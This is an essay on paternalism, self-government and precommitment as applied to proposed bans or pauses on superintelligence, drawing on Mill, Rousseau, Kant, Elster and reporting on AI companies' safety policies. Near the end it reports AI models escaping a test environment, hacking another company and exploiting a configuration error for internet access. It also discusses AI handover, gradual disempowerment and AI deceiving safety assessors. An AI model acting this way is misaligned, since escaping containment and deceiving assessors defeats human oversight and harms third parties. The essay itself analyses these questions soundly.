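For Feinberg, the life a person risks "belongs to him and to no one else", so the decision about what to do with it must be his. Feinberg does not count a person's own good as any reason for a criminal law against that person's voluntary choice. Kalle Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, finds this unreasonable. Under Feinberg's rule, eight billion willing deaths in the imaginary society would carry no weight in favour of a ban, which is hard to believe. A more moderate defender of autonomy could give those deaths weight and still oppose the ban, by holding that people's authority over their own lives usually matters more.

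The second objection is that officials make mistakes too. Legislators have the same biases as voters, and a ban gives them wide power. Mill thinks that governments are more likely to abuse the power to prevent crimes than the power to punish them, because almost any legitimate freedom could be described as making some crime easier. The "precursor" clause in the American bill is open to the same abuse, since an official could claim that a great many useful capabilities "could lead to" superintelligence. This is a reason for narrow definitions and independent review. It is a reason to have no ban only if officials are likely to make worse mistakes than developers.

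A third objection would apply even if officials never made mistakes. The philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that paternalism is presumptively wrong because it rests on a negative judgement about adults' ability to make effective decisions about their own good, and so diminishes their status as free and equal citizens. Quong allows that a policy's benefits can outweigh this wrong, but they don't remove it.

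Jonathan Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, replies that equal moral status has never meant equally good judgement. Everyone makes mistakes, and it is hard to see how acting on a justified belief about somebody's mistakes could lower her moral standing. Paternalism can, however, lower her social standing if her neighbours come to think she needs looking after. Turner concludes that states are better placed than individuals to act paternalistically. A friend who hides your cigarettes has judged you in particular and may think he has more willpower than you, whereas a general law singles nobody out. The state, as Turner puts it, "doesn't drink Coke or wear seatbelts", so it can't claim to be better at resisting temptation than its citizens.

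An AI ban fits this account well if it applies to everybody, including the legislators who vote for it and their expert advisers. The legislators could justify it by saying that no human yet knows how to control superintelligence, which insults nobody in particular. But if they exempted a government laboratory because they trusted their own people with the technology, the law would rank officials above citizens. Turner also admits that politicians sometimes feel contempt for the people they govern, and a ban defended by calling voters gullible would deserve Quong's criticism.

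### How much depends on the distinction

The soft view gives great importance to whether a choice is voluntary. Arneson doubts that voluntariness matters this much, since a person can live well through luck without ever choosing carefully, or make a series of careful choices that all end in disaster through bad luck.

Jason Hanna, who defends paternalism in *In Our Best Interest* (2018), challenges the distinction between soft and hard paternalism with cases where people are to blame for their own ignorance. Suppose the traveller passed three warning signs and refused to read them. If his ignorance makes his choice involuntary, others may stop him even though he chose to stay ignorant, and it is unclear why this respects his autonomy any better than hard paternalism does. If his choice still counts as voluntary, a soft paternalist has to let him fall into the river even though he doesn't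 know he is about to fall.

A society could easily have had years of public warnings about AI that most people ignored. A soft paternalist who still wants to stop that society from going ahead seems to care about what will happen to people as well as what they have chosen. That concern is reasonable, but it is also the hard paternalist's reason for intervening. The distinction still helps decide what lawmakers have to prove. To justify a soft pause, they need to show that people don't understand the risk, whereas a hard ban also requires them to show that the risk isn't worth taking for people who do.

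### Selling oneself into slavery

Mill makes one famous exception to his rule against protecting people from themselves. He thinks the law is right not to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. He argues that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and this choice would end it. Staying in a situation is usually some evidence that a person can bear it, but not when he is a slave and can't leave. Mill concludes that freedom cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free".

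Feinberg's view is more permissive. As Arneson explains, it gives people authority over their own future, and they may use that authority to give up later freedom and even the authority itself. On this view, an informed volunteer could become a slave.

If Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery is right, it also counts against a society that irrevocably hands control to AI. In one vote, the society would give up its power to hold any other vote that mattered. If people then lived under AI control for a century without protest, this would not show that they approved. The argument would apply even if the AI was kind, because it doesn't depend on the master being cruel.

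The argument allows some transfers of power. Mill accepts that ordinary life constantly requires people to agree to particular limits on their freedom, and a society that lets AI run its air traffic control can still switch back. People under an AI government might also keep far more personal freedom than a slave has, including the choice of whom to marry and what work to do, but they could not change the government. A man who sells himself gives up only his own freedom, whereas a society would also give up the freedom of its children and of anyone who voted no, so the harm principle already forbids most handovers. Under Mill's argument against slavery, the willing adults also cannot defend a handover by appealing to their own liberty.

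### The dispute over handing control to AI

AI leaders argued about such a handover in November 2026. Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer. They say that keeping control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters and stopping people from harming themselves. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called the idea terrible.

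Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug, and said that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its original report.

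The argument for a handover closely resembles Conly's argument for paternalism, with AI replacing officials. This is a problem for anyone who wants to ban superintelligence on the grounds that people predictably choose badly. If human error justifies rule by fallible legislators, it would seem to justify rule by a wiser machine even more. Supporters of a ban can avoid this problem by relying on the danger to third parties or, as Amodei does, by valuing self-government even when it produces worse decisions. The comparison with cars also leaves out Mill's main concern, freedom, since a passenger who dislikes being driven can get out, while a society may not be able to reverse a handover.

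Some people expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture that people in the industry accept it because they share the intuition "that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). An employee of a large AI company told Ruxandra Teslo that permanent rule by AI was not his "preferred outcome" but that nobody could now stop superintelligence (*Handing over humanity*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz knows of no better plan for avoiding a handover than not building superintelligence (*Being Against Handoverism*, 2026). People who give up control because they see no alternative are resigned to it, which falls well short of the voluntary choice that Feinberg would protect.

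A society might also lose control without deciding to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could weaken voting and consumer choice as it replaces human labour and thought, one small improvement at a time. Each step might look reversible, but people could not take back air traffic control, for example, once too few of them knew how to do it. Mill's remedy would then come too late, because no human court would have the power to undo the handover. A court can free someone who has sold himself because it is independent of his master.

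## Whether laws a democracy gives itself can be paternalistic

A parent and the child they restrict are different people, but when a democracy bans something, the people who make the law, directly or through representatives, seem to be the same people it restricts. Bernie Sanders appeals to this idea when he argues, in a statement from his Senate office, that "the American people and people throughout the world" must determine humanity's future. If the people restrict themselves, nobody is acting as their parent, and a democratic ban on superintelligence can't be paternalistic.

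### The argument from self-legislation

The classic version of this argument comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762). He looks for a form of society that protects each member with the strength of all, but in which each may "still obey himself alone". His solution is for everyone to hand over all their rights to the whole community. Since these terms are the same for all, nobody has an interest in making them burdensome for others. Nobody ends up with a master, because each person gains the same power over the others that they gain over him. Each citizen then helps to make the laws as a member of the sovereign and obeys them as a subject.

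Immanuel Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), offers a reason to think that laws a democracy gives itself don't wrong anyone, since people can't act unjustly towards themselves. He holds that deciding for another person is an injustice, so the law has to come from the will of the entire people.

But Kant thought a government could be paternalistic. He called even a kind government "the greatest conceivable despotism" if it treats its subjects as children who can't tell what is good for them. In his view, laws should protect each person's freedom to pursue happiness in their own way, and should not try to make people happy. A fairly elected parliament could still break that rule.

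### Authors and subjects

The main reply to the argument is that the people who make a law are never exactly the people who have to obey it. Mill distrusted talk of "self-government" for this reason, and added that the will of the people in practice means the will of the largest or most active part of them. A ban on superintelligence would bind people who voted against it or didn't vote, children, and foreign residents who aren't allowed to vote.

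In Kant's theory, only men who supported themselves independently could vote, which excluded all women as well as servants, shop assistants and labourers. The people excluded still had to obey the law, and Kant described them as sharing in its protection. If the voters had passed a law to keep women out of dangerous jobs for the women's own good, it would have been paternalistic towards women, even if the men had banned themselves from the same jobs.

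Rousseau asks what right a hundred men who want a master have to vote on behalf of ten who don't. He answers that majority rule binds people only because everybody agreed to it once, when they formed the society. In "Voting", a later chapter of *The Social Contract*, he adds that anyone who objected then isn't a member, and that once the state exists, living in its territory counts as consent. Treating residence as consent is unconvincing for people who could never afford to leave, and it fails for a worldwide ban, because people who objected would have nowhere to go.

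Rousseau has another answer for the citizen who loses a vote. He argues that when an assembly votes on a law, each citizen gives an opinion on whether the proposal matches the general will, which is what they all want as members of the community. A citizen who loses the vote was therefore mistaken about the general will, and if his side had won, he would have got the opposite of what he really wanted. Rousseau admits that this argument holds only while the majority still expresses the general will.

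A dying man may accept that banning superintelligence is best for the community and still vote against the ban because he wants to live, so his vote needn't come from a mistake about the common good. Insisting that he really wants the ban means claiming to know his will better than he does, which is very close to the attitude people object to in paternalism.

### Why authority is different from consent

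People who lose a vote may still have a duty to obey. Suppose a woman campaigns against a ban and loses a fair referendum. She hasn't consented to the ban, but she can consistently believe both that it is a mistake and that the government should enforce it, because she thinks fair votes should settle such questions.

*Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* distinguishes consent from democratic authority. If a person consents to a restriction, it doesn't limit her liberty, so there is nothing to justify. If she doesn't consent, the restriction does limit her liberty, although a vote by a legitimate parliament may justify it. Liberals typically hold that a policy can be illiberal even if a democracy adopted it. Consent can also exist without democratic authority. If a dictator banned superintelligence and every inhabitant was glad, they would all have consented to the ban without a vote.

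Pointing to a fair vote is a good reply to someone who complains that lawmakers had no right to decide, but not to someone who complains that they decided for his own good. Elected legislatures passed the helmet laws that philosophers use as the standard example of paternalism.

People sometimes defend workplace safety rules as the will of the majority and conclude that they aren't paternalistic. Norman Daniels replied that libertarians regard a minority's autonomy as a right, which a majority may not suspend. His reply is strong when the minority endangers only itself, but much weaker when the minority wants to do something that could kill the majority.

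Kant tries to do without actual consent. He treats the original contract as an idea for testing laws rather than a historical event. A law is just if a whole people could possibly agree to it, even if they would probably refuse if asked. A war tax that falls proportionately on everyone passes, but one that exempts some landowners and burdens others of the same class doesn't. By this test, a ban on superintelligence could be just if it applied to every company, but not if it exempted one that the government favoured. The test can detect unfair laws, but it can't show that a society restricted itself, because people who could agree to a law may not have done so.

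### Who restricts whom

Whether a democratic ban is paternalistic depends on whose wishes the legislators follow and whom they are trying to protect.

Suppose most voters want a launch banned for their own safety, and legislators ban it for that reason. The ban isn't paternalistic towards those voters, because they asked for it. It also isn't paternalistic towards people who would rather take the risk, if legislators apply it to them only because a launch would endanger their neighbours.

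Suppose most voters oppose a ban, and legislators pass it because they think the voters are wrong about their own interests. This is paternalistic towards the voters who object. A legislator could reply that people elected her to use her judgement. That is a good answer to people who knew she might overrule them on this question, but not to people who chose her for her tax policy. Voters can remove her at the next election, which makes the paternalism easier to correct, but the ban was still paternalistic. Someone who thinks the state should save individuals from their own bad choices can hardly object in principle to overruling voters, since people also make mistakes when they vote, and those mistakes can harm everybody.

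Polls find that most people in the United States want to wait on superintelligence. If legislators overruled the public for its own good, they would more likely do so by allowing superintelligence than by banning it.

Paternalism is clearest when a majority restricts a minority for the minority's good. Suppose people who have never wanted an AI companion vote to ban AI companions because they think the lonely adults who enjoy them would be better off with human friends. Rousseau expected people not to burden one another if the law applied equally to everyone. This ban does apply to everyone, but that doesn't protect the lonely adults, because the majority gives up nothing it wanted.

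### One law, many motives

It is often hard to tell which of these situations a law fits, because legislators vote for the same law for different reasons. Grill mentions benefits to the people restricted, benefits to others, party loyalty and career advancement, among other motives. A legislator's motive for a vote can also differ from the justification they give in public.

For an action to be paternalistic, some philosophers think benevolence must be the only reason for it, some think it must be the main reason, and others think any benevolent reason is enough. The strictest and loosest standards give strange results in a parliament. If 300 of 500 members vote for a ban, 299 to protect people from themselves and one to please her party, the law isn't paternalistic on the strictest standard. If 299 vote for it for national security and one to protect people from themselves, it is paternalistic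 on the loosest.

John Kleinig suggested a more sensible standard, by which a law is paternalistic if it needed the benevolent reason to pass. If 60 of the 300 voted to protect people from themselves, the ban would have failed without them, because only 240 votes would have remained and a majority is 251. If only 40 did, it would have passed anyway. But this standard can make a law's classification depend on a handful of votes. The same ban could be paternalistic in one parliament and not in another, even if the same 200 members voted against it for the same reasons in both.

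Joel Feinberg avoids counting motives by looking for a law's implicit rationale, the general understanding of what the law is for, which explains why it stays in force. A legislator's wish to be re-elected then doesn't affect how we classify a helmet law. This works well for old laws with an obvious purpose, but there is no settled understanding yet of what a proposed ban is for. A law's purpose can also change. People might adopt a ban to prevent an AI takeover and keep it fifty years later mainly because it protects their jobs.

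Douglas Husak also worries that motives are hard to discover and change over time. He proposes to judge a law by its best rationale, meaning the reason that best supports it, whoever holds that reason. But as Grill points out and Husak admits, if people's own good is never a good reason for interfering with them, it can never be the best rationale for a law. A convinced anti-paternalist would then have to say that no law is paternalistic, including the ones he most wants to condemn. Husak could ask instead what the best rationale would be if benevolence were a good reason, but that makes the definition rather contrived.

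Grill proposes that we stop classifying laws as paternalistic or not. On his view, only the combination of an interference and a reason for it can be paternalistic. Suppose two people force an addict into rehab. One is motivated by concern for the addict but justifies the decision by the benefit to the addict's family. The other is motivated by concern for the family but justifies the decision by the benefit to the addict. On Grill's view, the first person's motive and the second person's justification are paternalistic, and there is no further fact about whether sending the addict to rehab was paternalistic.

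Grill concedes that this can make the answer to "is this paternalism?" very long. The proposal is still the most useful of the three for judging a ban, because it lets opponents of paternalism set aside the reasons they reject and see whether the others justify the ban. If protecting unwilling people is enough to justify it, it doesn't matter much that some legislators also wanted to protect the willing.

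### The reasons for banning superintelligence

Supporters of a ban have given many different reasons. Hardin's (2026) press release about the Statement on Superintelligence, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, mentions lost jobs, lost civil liberties, damage to human dignity, threats to national security, and extinction. Roll Call reports that Sanders has also warned of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl and of dangers to the financial system.

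National security and concentrated power are reasons to protect the public from a few companies, so they aren't paternalistic reasons. The risk of extinction is a paternalistic reason only when someone uses it to argue for stopping a person who is willing to take that risk, for the sake of that person's own life.

A ban meant to protect jobs is harder to classify. Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, asks how people will support their families if machines do most work better than they can. Protecting workers when other people's decisions would take away their income isn't paternalistic. But some people think work is good for us even if we don't need the money. A ban based on that belief would be paternalistic towards anybody who would happily live on a public dividend without working.

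The reasons closest to paternalism concern how people live with AI. In the same article, Sanders worries about teenagers who become lonelier as they make "friendships" with AI. (He was arguing for a moratorium on new data centres, not for the superintelligence ban.) Even Mill would allow the state to protect teenagers, but the same argument applied to adults would be paternalistic. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the Statement, complained that AI could "turn us all into slop junkies". A ban for that reason would be paternalistic towards people who enjoy such content.

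Another signatory, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, called creating superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. If he means that creating them would be wrong even if it harmed nobody, his reason is neither paternalistic nor about protecting others, and the harm principle rules it out as grounds for a law.

The three proposals give different results for the American bill. Feinberg would look at its apparent function. The long prison terms and the clause on disempowering humanity, both of which Sanders and Casar emphasise, suggest that it is meant to protect the public from a catastrophe. On this reading it isn't paternalistic. Husak would probably agree, since the danger to unwilling people is the strongest reason for the bill. Grill would classify each supporter's reasons separately, so a senator who voted for the bill to save adults from slop would have a paternalistic reason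 even though most of her colleagues didn't.

### How a society could adopt a ban

The claim that a society has restricted itself is weakest when the restriction is an executive order, which a single official issues. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order in September to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. That order was based on a statute, but a governor who banned superintelligence on his own initiative could cite only his election as evidence of the public's consent. Rousseau allows a ruler's commands to count as the general will if the people are free to oppose them but stay silent. But people may be silent because they haven't heard of an order or don't understand it.

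A statute has a better claim to be self-imposed, because elected representatives debate it in public and their successors can repeal it. Rousseau would have rejected even this claim, since he thought that a law is void unless the people ratify it in person, and that the English were free only while they were electing their members of parliament. Kant was more practical and accepted the votes of delegates in a large nation. Still, the link between voters and a statute can be weak. If 51% of legislators pass a ban, and each of them won 51% of the vote in districts of equal size, their supporters make up only about 26% of voters, and many of those supporters may have had other issues in mind when they voted.

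A referendum puts the question to voters directly, so it gives the best evidence that a society chose the restriction. But the restriction still binds people who didn't vote for it. If 60% of adults vote and 55% of them approve a ban, only a third of all adults have voted for it. A referendum also makes the problem of mixed motives worse, because millions of people vote in private without having to give a reason.

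Rousseau suggests two rules for how large a majority should be. Graver questions should need a majority closer to unanimity, while urgent ones should need less, and a majority of one is enough when people must decide at once. Decisions about superintelligence may be both grave and urgent. A reasonable compromise would be to let a bare majority impose a short pause but require a much larger one for a permanent ban. Permission to launch a superintelligence should need the largest majority of all, because a later vote might not be able to reverse the launch.

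An opinion poll is no substitute for a referendum, because its respondents are not making a decision that binds anyone. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether it approved of their work, and added, "We did", but the institute had polled only Americans.

In a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot hears from experts and discusses a question at length before making recommendations. Its members can become much better informed than most voters, and they don't have to worry about re-election. But the public hasn't chosen them, and a hundred people can't consent on behalf of millions. Their conclusions are better evidence of what an informed public would want than of what the public has agreed to. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the country's abortion law, and voters then removed the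 constitutional ban in a 2018 referendum. A government could do the same for superintelligence and ask the assembly to compare a ban, a pause and safety standards, so that voters wouldn't have to choose between a ban and nothing.

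## Whether a society can bind itself in advance

A society that votes for a pause on superintelligence might want to end it a few years later, when a launch looks more tempting. Keeping the pause in force would then override the society's current wishes for its own good, which sounds paternalistic. A defender could reply that the society asked for this through precommitment, meaning that it restricted its later options because it expected to choose badly.

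### Ulysses and the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear them and survive, so on the advice of the goddess Circe he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. He begs when he hears the song, and they tie him tighter. They untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

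The crew restrain Ulysses for his own good while he demands his release, but this isn't paternalistic, because he consented beforehand. Grill points out in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* that it doesn't matter whose idea the ropes were. If the sailors had suggested them and Ulysses had agreed, he would still have consented.

Several features of the story make this consent convincing. The man who is tied up gives the order himself, with a clear head, and he foresees what will distort his judgement. The crew follow his instructions instead of deciding for themselves what is good for him, and they know when to untie him. If they had tied him up on their own initiative, or kept him tied all the way home, they would have been holding him without his consent.

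The political theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). As Bruno Verbeek explains Elster's definition, a person commits herself if she does something now that removes some of the options she would otherwise have later. By this test, a company that writes "we will stop" in a policy hasn't committed itself if it can delete the sentence.

### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

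Some people with bipolar disorder or recurring psychosis make a similar arrangement, known as a Ulysses contract or self-binding directive. A woman might write while she is well that if she stops sleeping and starts giving away her savings, her doctors should take her to hospital and treat her even if she refuses. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008. In a British survey that Tania Gergel and colleagues published in 2021, 82% of the 565 people with bipolar disorder who explained their views favoured these directives, mostly because they expected illness to distort their thinking.

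A psychiatric advance directive matters most early in an episode, when a patient may still understand what she is refusing. Once she is a danger to herself or others, the law in many countries lets doctors treat her against her will, with or without a directive. Supporters say that doctors who follow the directive before that point are carrying out her own considered decision. Critics reply that a competent adult may change her mind, so treating her then is hard paternalism even if she agreed to it in advance. They also ask why her calm self should have authority over her manic self, since some people value their manic periods, and whether her family pressed her to sign.

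Safeguards can meet some of these worries. A doctor can check that the patient is competent when she signs, the directive can name specific warning signs, and a judge can confirm that they have appeared. She can also cancel the directive whenever she is well. But her choice is credible mainly because she has usually been ill before. She knows what an episode does to her and how she felt afterwards about the treatment, whereas no society has that kind of experience with superintelligence.

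### Constitutions as self-binding

Many writers have compared constitutions to the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast. *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster's later book, describes the idea that a society creates a constitution to protect itself against its own predictable tendency to decide unwisely. In the seventeenth century, Spinoza gave an early version. He cited the Book of Daniel, in which even the kings of Persia could not repeal an established law, and compared a king's ministers to Ulysses' crew, who followed his original order by ignoring his later ones.

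The Persian example is less reassuring than Spinoza suggests, because the law that bound the king served the officials who had drafted it. In the Bible, jealous officials design a decree to trap Daniel and persuade King Darius to sign it. Darius spends a day looking for a way to save Daniel, fails, and has him thrown to the lions.

Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional claim that precommitment is a calm decision that prevents passionate ones. For example, people who value free speech in calm times may want to silence an unpopular group after an attack, and a constitution makes that harder. But constitutions last much longer than panics, and Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over our lives. According to adambrown.info's summary, he answers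 that an inherited constitution can protect democratic deliberation as well as limit it. A rule against cancelling elections removes one option from the majority but preserves all the choices that future elections will offer.

Holmes's argument gives some support to a constitutional ban on AI that could disempower humanity, since such AI might end a society's ability to decide anything. It gives much less support to a constitutional ban on every machine that matches people at many tasks, because that would be a policy about one technology, which later majorities could reasonably want to reconsider.

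### The critics

Elster came to doubt the comparison. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) credits a critical remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that people in politics only ever try to bind others, never themselves. Elster finds this too stark, but nearer the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially a form of self-binding. He adds that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. In another essay, Elster warns that treating a collectivity as one large individual can be very misleading.

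*Constitutional Precommitment* (2009) offers one possible test of whether a divided community still counts as binding itself. It proposes that people who suffer systematic discrimination or violations of their rights are not partners in self-government, and that a community which treats them this way has split into rulers and ruled. The test also covers how a community shares burdens. By that standard, a society that paused AI would have a better claim to be binding itself if it spent heavily on ordinary medical research for the patients who lost most than if it left them to bear their losses alone.

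The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), objects that citizens who disagree about basic rights have thought about the question and reached different answers, unlike a man under a spell. He imagines Bridget, who settles on one faith after long uncertainty, locks up her theological library and gives a friend the key, with orders never to return it. When her doubts come back and she asks for the key, it is far from obvious that the friend should refuse. Bridget's doubts are part of her thinking, whereas a drunk man who wants his car keys isn't thinking clearly.

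Waldron's objection is serious for an AI pause. If opponents of the pause win an election in 2030 because voters now think the danger was exaggerated, supporters can't dismiss the result as voters giving in to temptation. They would need evidence, other than the disagreement itself, that something had impaired the voters' judgement.

Thomas Jefferson argued that the dead should not rule the living. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he used French mortality tables to calculate that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that period. With modern life expectancy, the period would be well over 30 years. He thought the power to repeal them was not enough, because factions and private interests can obstruct repeal even when most people want it. Madison replied that later generations inherit improvements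 as well as debts, and that regular expiry would leave property and law unsettled.

Jefferson's argument favours a pause that lapses unless a new vote renews it, so its supporters have to keep making a convincing case for it. But the pause might lapse just when the temptation it guards against is greatest.

### Testing an AI pause against the story

A pause is closest to self-binding when the people it restricts ask for it. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories are asking for restrictions that would apply to them too. But many of their colleagues and shareholders have not asked for any, and most members of the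 public who want a pause would never have built superintelligence themselves. As Seip would have expected, the bill from Sanders and Casar mainly restricts companies for the sake of everyone else.

Another problem is that everyone may already be under the pressures that binding in advance is meant to guard against. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI buildout as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, with roughly 40% of the stock market tied to it. A voter whose pension depends on AI shares may not judge a pause calmly, nor may one who has just read about AI agents breaking into computers. Still, binding in advance only requires that people judge better now than they will later, which seems likely if their dependence on AI keeps growing.

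Profit and rivalry between developers are the most obvious influences that distort a society's later judgment, and reliance on AI advice is a less familiar one. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude now accounts for more than 80% of contributions to the company's codebase. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) anticipates a stage at which AI systems might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and also be very good at deceiving people and manipulating evidence. A society that asked such systems whether to end a pause would be taking advice from the source of the danger the pause was meant to guard against.

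But not every later change of mind is a distortion. In Homer, Ulysses can ignore the Sirens' offer of knowledge because Circe has told him what happens to sailors who accept it. A society in 2026 cannot know what it will have learned by 2035. If it wants to lift the pause then, it may have given in to temptation, or it may have discovered how to control superintelligence. Lawmakers could decide in advance which reasons for lifting the pause will count. They might exclude the claim that a rival is ahead, along with any safety assessment that rests mainly on an AI's statements, but accept a safety result that independent researchers have reproduced.

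Someone would also have to enforce the restrictions. Ulysses' crew were reliable because they couldn't hear the song, and officials would need similar protection from temptation. The American bill relies on a new federal department, which would presumably answer to a president who might want to win the race. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, thinks it should be illegal for companies to take risks with human survival unless a neutral third party certifies that they meet clear safety standards. Rules against certifiers owning AI shares, or taking jobs at AI companies soon afterwards, would provide that protection. But even honest certifiers would have to judge what "safe" means, and Waldron points out that handing a question over to someone else's judgement is different from binding oneself in advance.

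Ulysses' crew could see when the ship had passed the Sirens' island and it was safe to untie him. A pause can also have a set point for ending or reconsidering it, such as when a system passes a test or on a date for a new vote. The story can justify at most a pause, because a permanent ban has no such point.

### Before and after a danger sign

Timing affects whether a pause is self-binding. If countries and companies agree in January to stop when a particular danger sign appears, and it appears in June, they are carrying out their own plan. If a legislature first thinks of a pause in June, it is regulating, and has to justify the pause on other grounds, such as danger to third parties.

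An early agreement is also easier to reach fairly, because nobody knows yet whose system will trigger it. Once a system has triggered it, the company responsible has a reason to deny the danger and its rivals have a reason to exaggerate it. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports Anthropic's argument that the time to agree on a brake is while AI only partly builds its own successors. Carlsmith supports "building the brakes" now, so that society can use them if stronger evidence of danger appears. People who doubt the danger can accept this more easily than an immediate pause, since unused brakes have few downsides.

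The disadvantage of agreeing early is that people may describe the danger sign badly before they have seen one. The agreement could avoid part of this problem by settling who decides, how long the first pause lasts and what research may continue, while leaving the technical tests open to revision.

### How companies' promises to stop have fared

AI companies began adopting conditional commitments of this kind in 2023, and several have since met the conditions or come close. Anthropic's original policy specified the safeguards that each level of AI capability would need. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities advanced faster than the company's safety procedures.

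Anthropic's promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The next version extended the exception to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy in 2025. According to the policy's changelog, in March it dropped a commitment to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. In May, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it decided that its security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the relevant dangers came more from users getting round a model's restrictions than from employees stealing the model. That may be right,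 but the timing suggests that Anthropic was adjusting its own constraints as they took effect.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) blamed an anti-regulatory political climate, safeguards that a single company might find impossible to build, and thresholds that had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer studies could be finished.

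In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, rejects the idea of "binding ourselves to the mast." He thinks that rigid commitments can tie a company to the wrong action, and that a responsible company that stops alone may only fall behind. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced Anthropic to slow down or pause, so he felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable calls. But a promise to stop when danger is found gives whoever assesses the danger a reason not to find it, which is a good argument for having someone else do the assessment.

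Anthropic now promises that if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think the company broke its commitments. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

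OpenAI loosened its rules in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it said it might release a model with a "critical" level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Its *Preparedness Framework* still required safeguards while any model with that level of risk was being developed. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development, as the framework required.

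Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused development over safety. The pause followed the finding about Astra and a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says its largest planned training run would stay on hold until the company had more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

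OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that, at a staff meeting, Sam Altman raised the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement might be hard to reach. That month, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company again paused training of its most capable models. In October it announced that it had resumed training, with tighter security and no internet access.

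### Self-binding without an outside enforcer

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone who is bound only to himself is not bound, because whoever can bind can also release. The AI companies' safety commitments have this weakness. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, although a committee of the board oversees their decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. The staff who monitor risks also depend on the company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this.

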